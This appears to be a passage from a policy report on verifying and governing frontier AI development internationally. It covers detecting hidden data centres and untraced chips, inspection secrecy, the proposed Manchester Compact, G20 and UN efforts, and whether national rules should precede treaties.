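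The last possibility is a hidden data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the assumed chip speed, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. Sales records would help, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

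Baker and colleagues suggest that if the figures did not add up, an inspector could ask for an explanation, then investigate further, and eventually demand that the site pause. The inspector could not revoke the developer's licence, and the American authority would have to enforce the demand to pause. If the authority had known about a secret run and said nothing, other countries could reasonably treat the violation as the government's own.

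### Secrecy and sovereignty

Inspections could expose a company's most valuable secrets. Belfield recounts that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. The fear is at least as reasonable in AI, where a thief could copy a model worth billions of dollars onto a few storage drives. Inspectors could limit the danger by examining only a few randomly chosen racks for tampering and relying on remote monitoring for the rest. Spies would also target the monitoring equipment, so both sides would need to be able to examine its design.

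Governments may also refuse on principle. The United States has rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control", the Deccan Herald reported after India's prime minister called for a global compact on AI. Countries without frontier developers object instead that an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would permanently divide the world into countries allowed to have advanced AI and countries that are not. The treaty's history suggests that many would join anyway if they got something valuable in return, such as chips or access to models.

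An agreement could reduce both problems by leaving the most intrusive work to national inspectors and having foreign inspectors check samples of it. This would work only if the national body were independent enough for foreigners to trust its findings, which is another reason to limit a president's power over its decisions.

### The Manchester Compact and other current efforts

For the Manchester Compact that Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree in 2027, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

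- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. It has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

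The announcement does not mention an inspectorate or penalties. Anything stronger would also conflict with a recent G20 agreement. In September 2026 all G20 members, including China and Russia, backed an American-led accord that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

A more achievable first step would be a duty to warn other countries about incidents that affect them, such as the Medicare breach in Australia. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. A similar rule for AI would not require inspectors or access to anyone's models.

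Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want leading developers to agree on limits, perhaps measured by perplexity. This would not need a treaty, and a few American companies could settle on a limit within months if antitrust law allowed it. But each would worry about developers that had not signed, and none could punish a signatory that cheated. A national authority could make the limit a licence condition for every domestic developer, then offer it to other governments as a basis for negotiation.

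In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to publish a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel cannot prescribe policies, and its remit excludes military AI. It could still be useful because governments disagree about how dangerous frontier models are. National testing institutes could help by giving the panel comparable results, though a yearly report will always be somewhat out of date.

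### Which should come first

National bodies have to come first in practice, because an international inspector needs declarations to check and a certifier needs a regulator to audit. Nuclear regulation followed roughly this order. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, the IAEA followed in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Belfield notes that countries did not agree on the IAEA's inspection model until the early 1970s. If an international agreement on AI took as long, a country that waited for a treaty would spend more than a decade without rules. The United States also has so many of the world's advanced chips that its own law would immediately cover much of the problem.

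The case for seeking agreement first is that countries may refuse to restrain themselves alone. Baker and colleagues report that American and Chinese lawmakers both appear to have retreated from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. Delay is also a risk, because an agreement that inspectors could verify in 2027 might be unverifiable by 2032. As developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips, they can use smaller sites, which inspectors will find much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail.

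Whether a government should adopt a rule before seeking international agreement depends on how much the rule would disadvantage a country that adopts it alone. Security standards, testing and incident reports make a country safer even if no other country adopts them, and they slow development only a little, so there is no good reason to wait. A long pause or a tight limit on capability growth could give rivals the lead, so a government should normally seek agreement before imposing one, unless the danger is so immediate that even a short lead is not worth having. Negotiations and research on verification should start now, alongside the national laws. The most urgent task is to register advanced chips as they leave the factory, because inspectors may never find chips that companies sell without a record.
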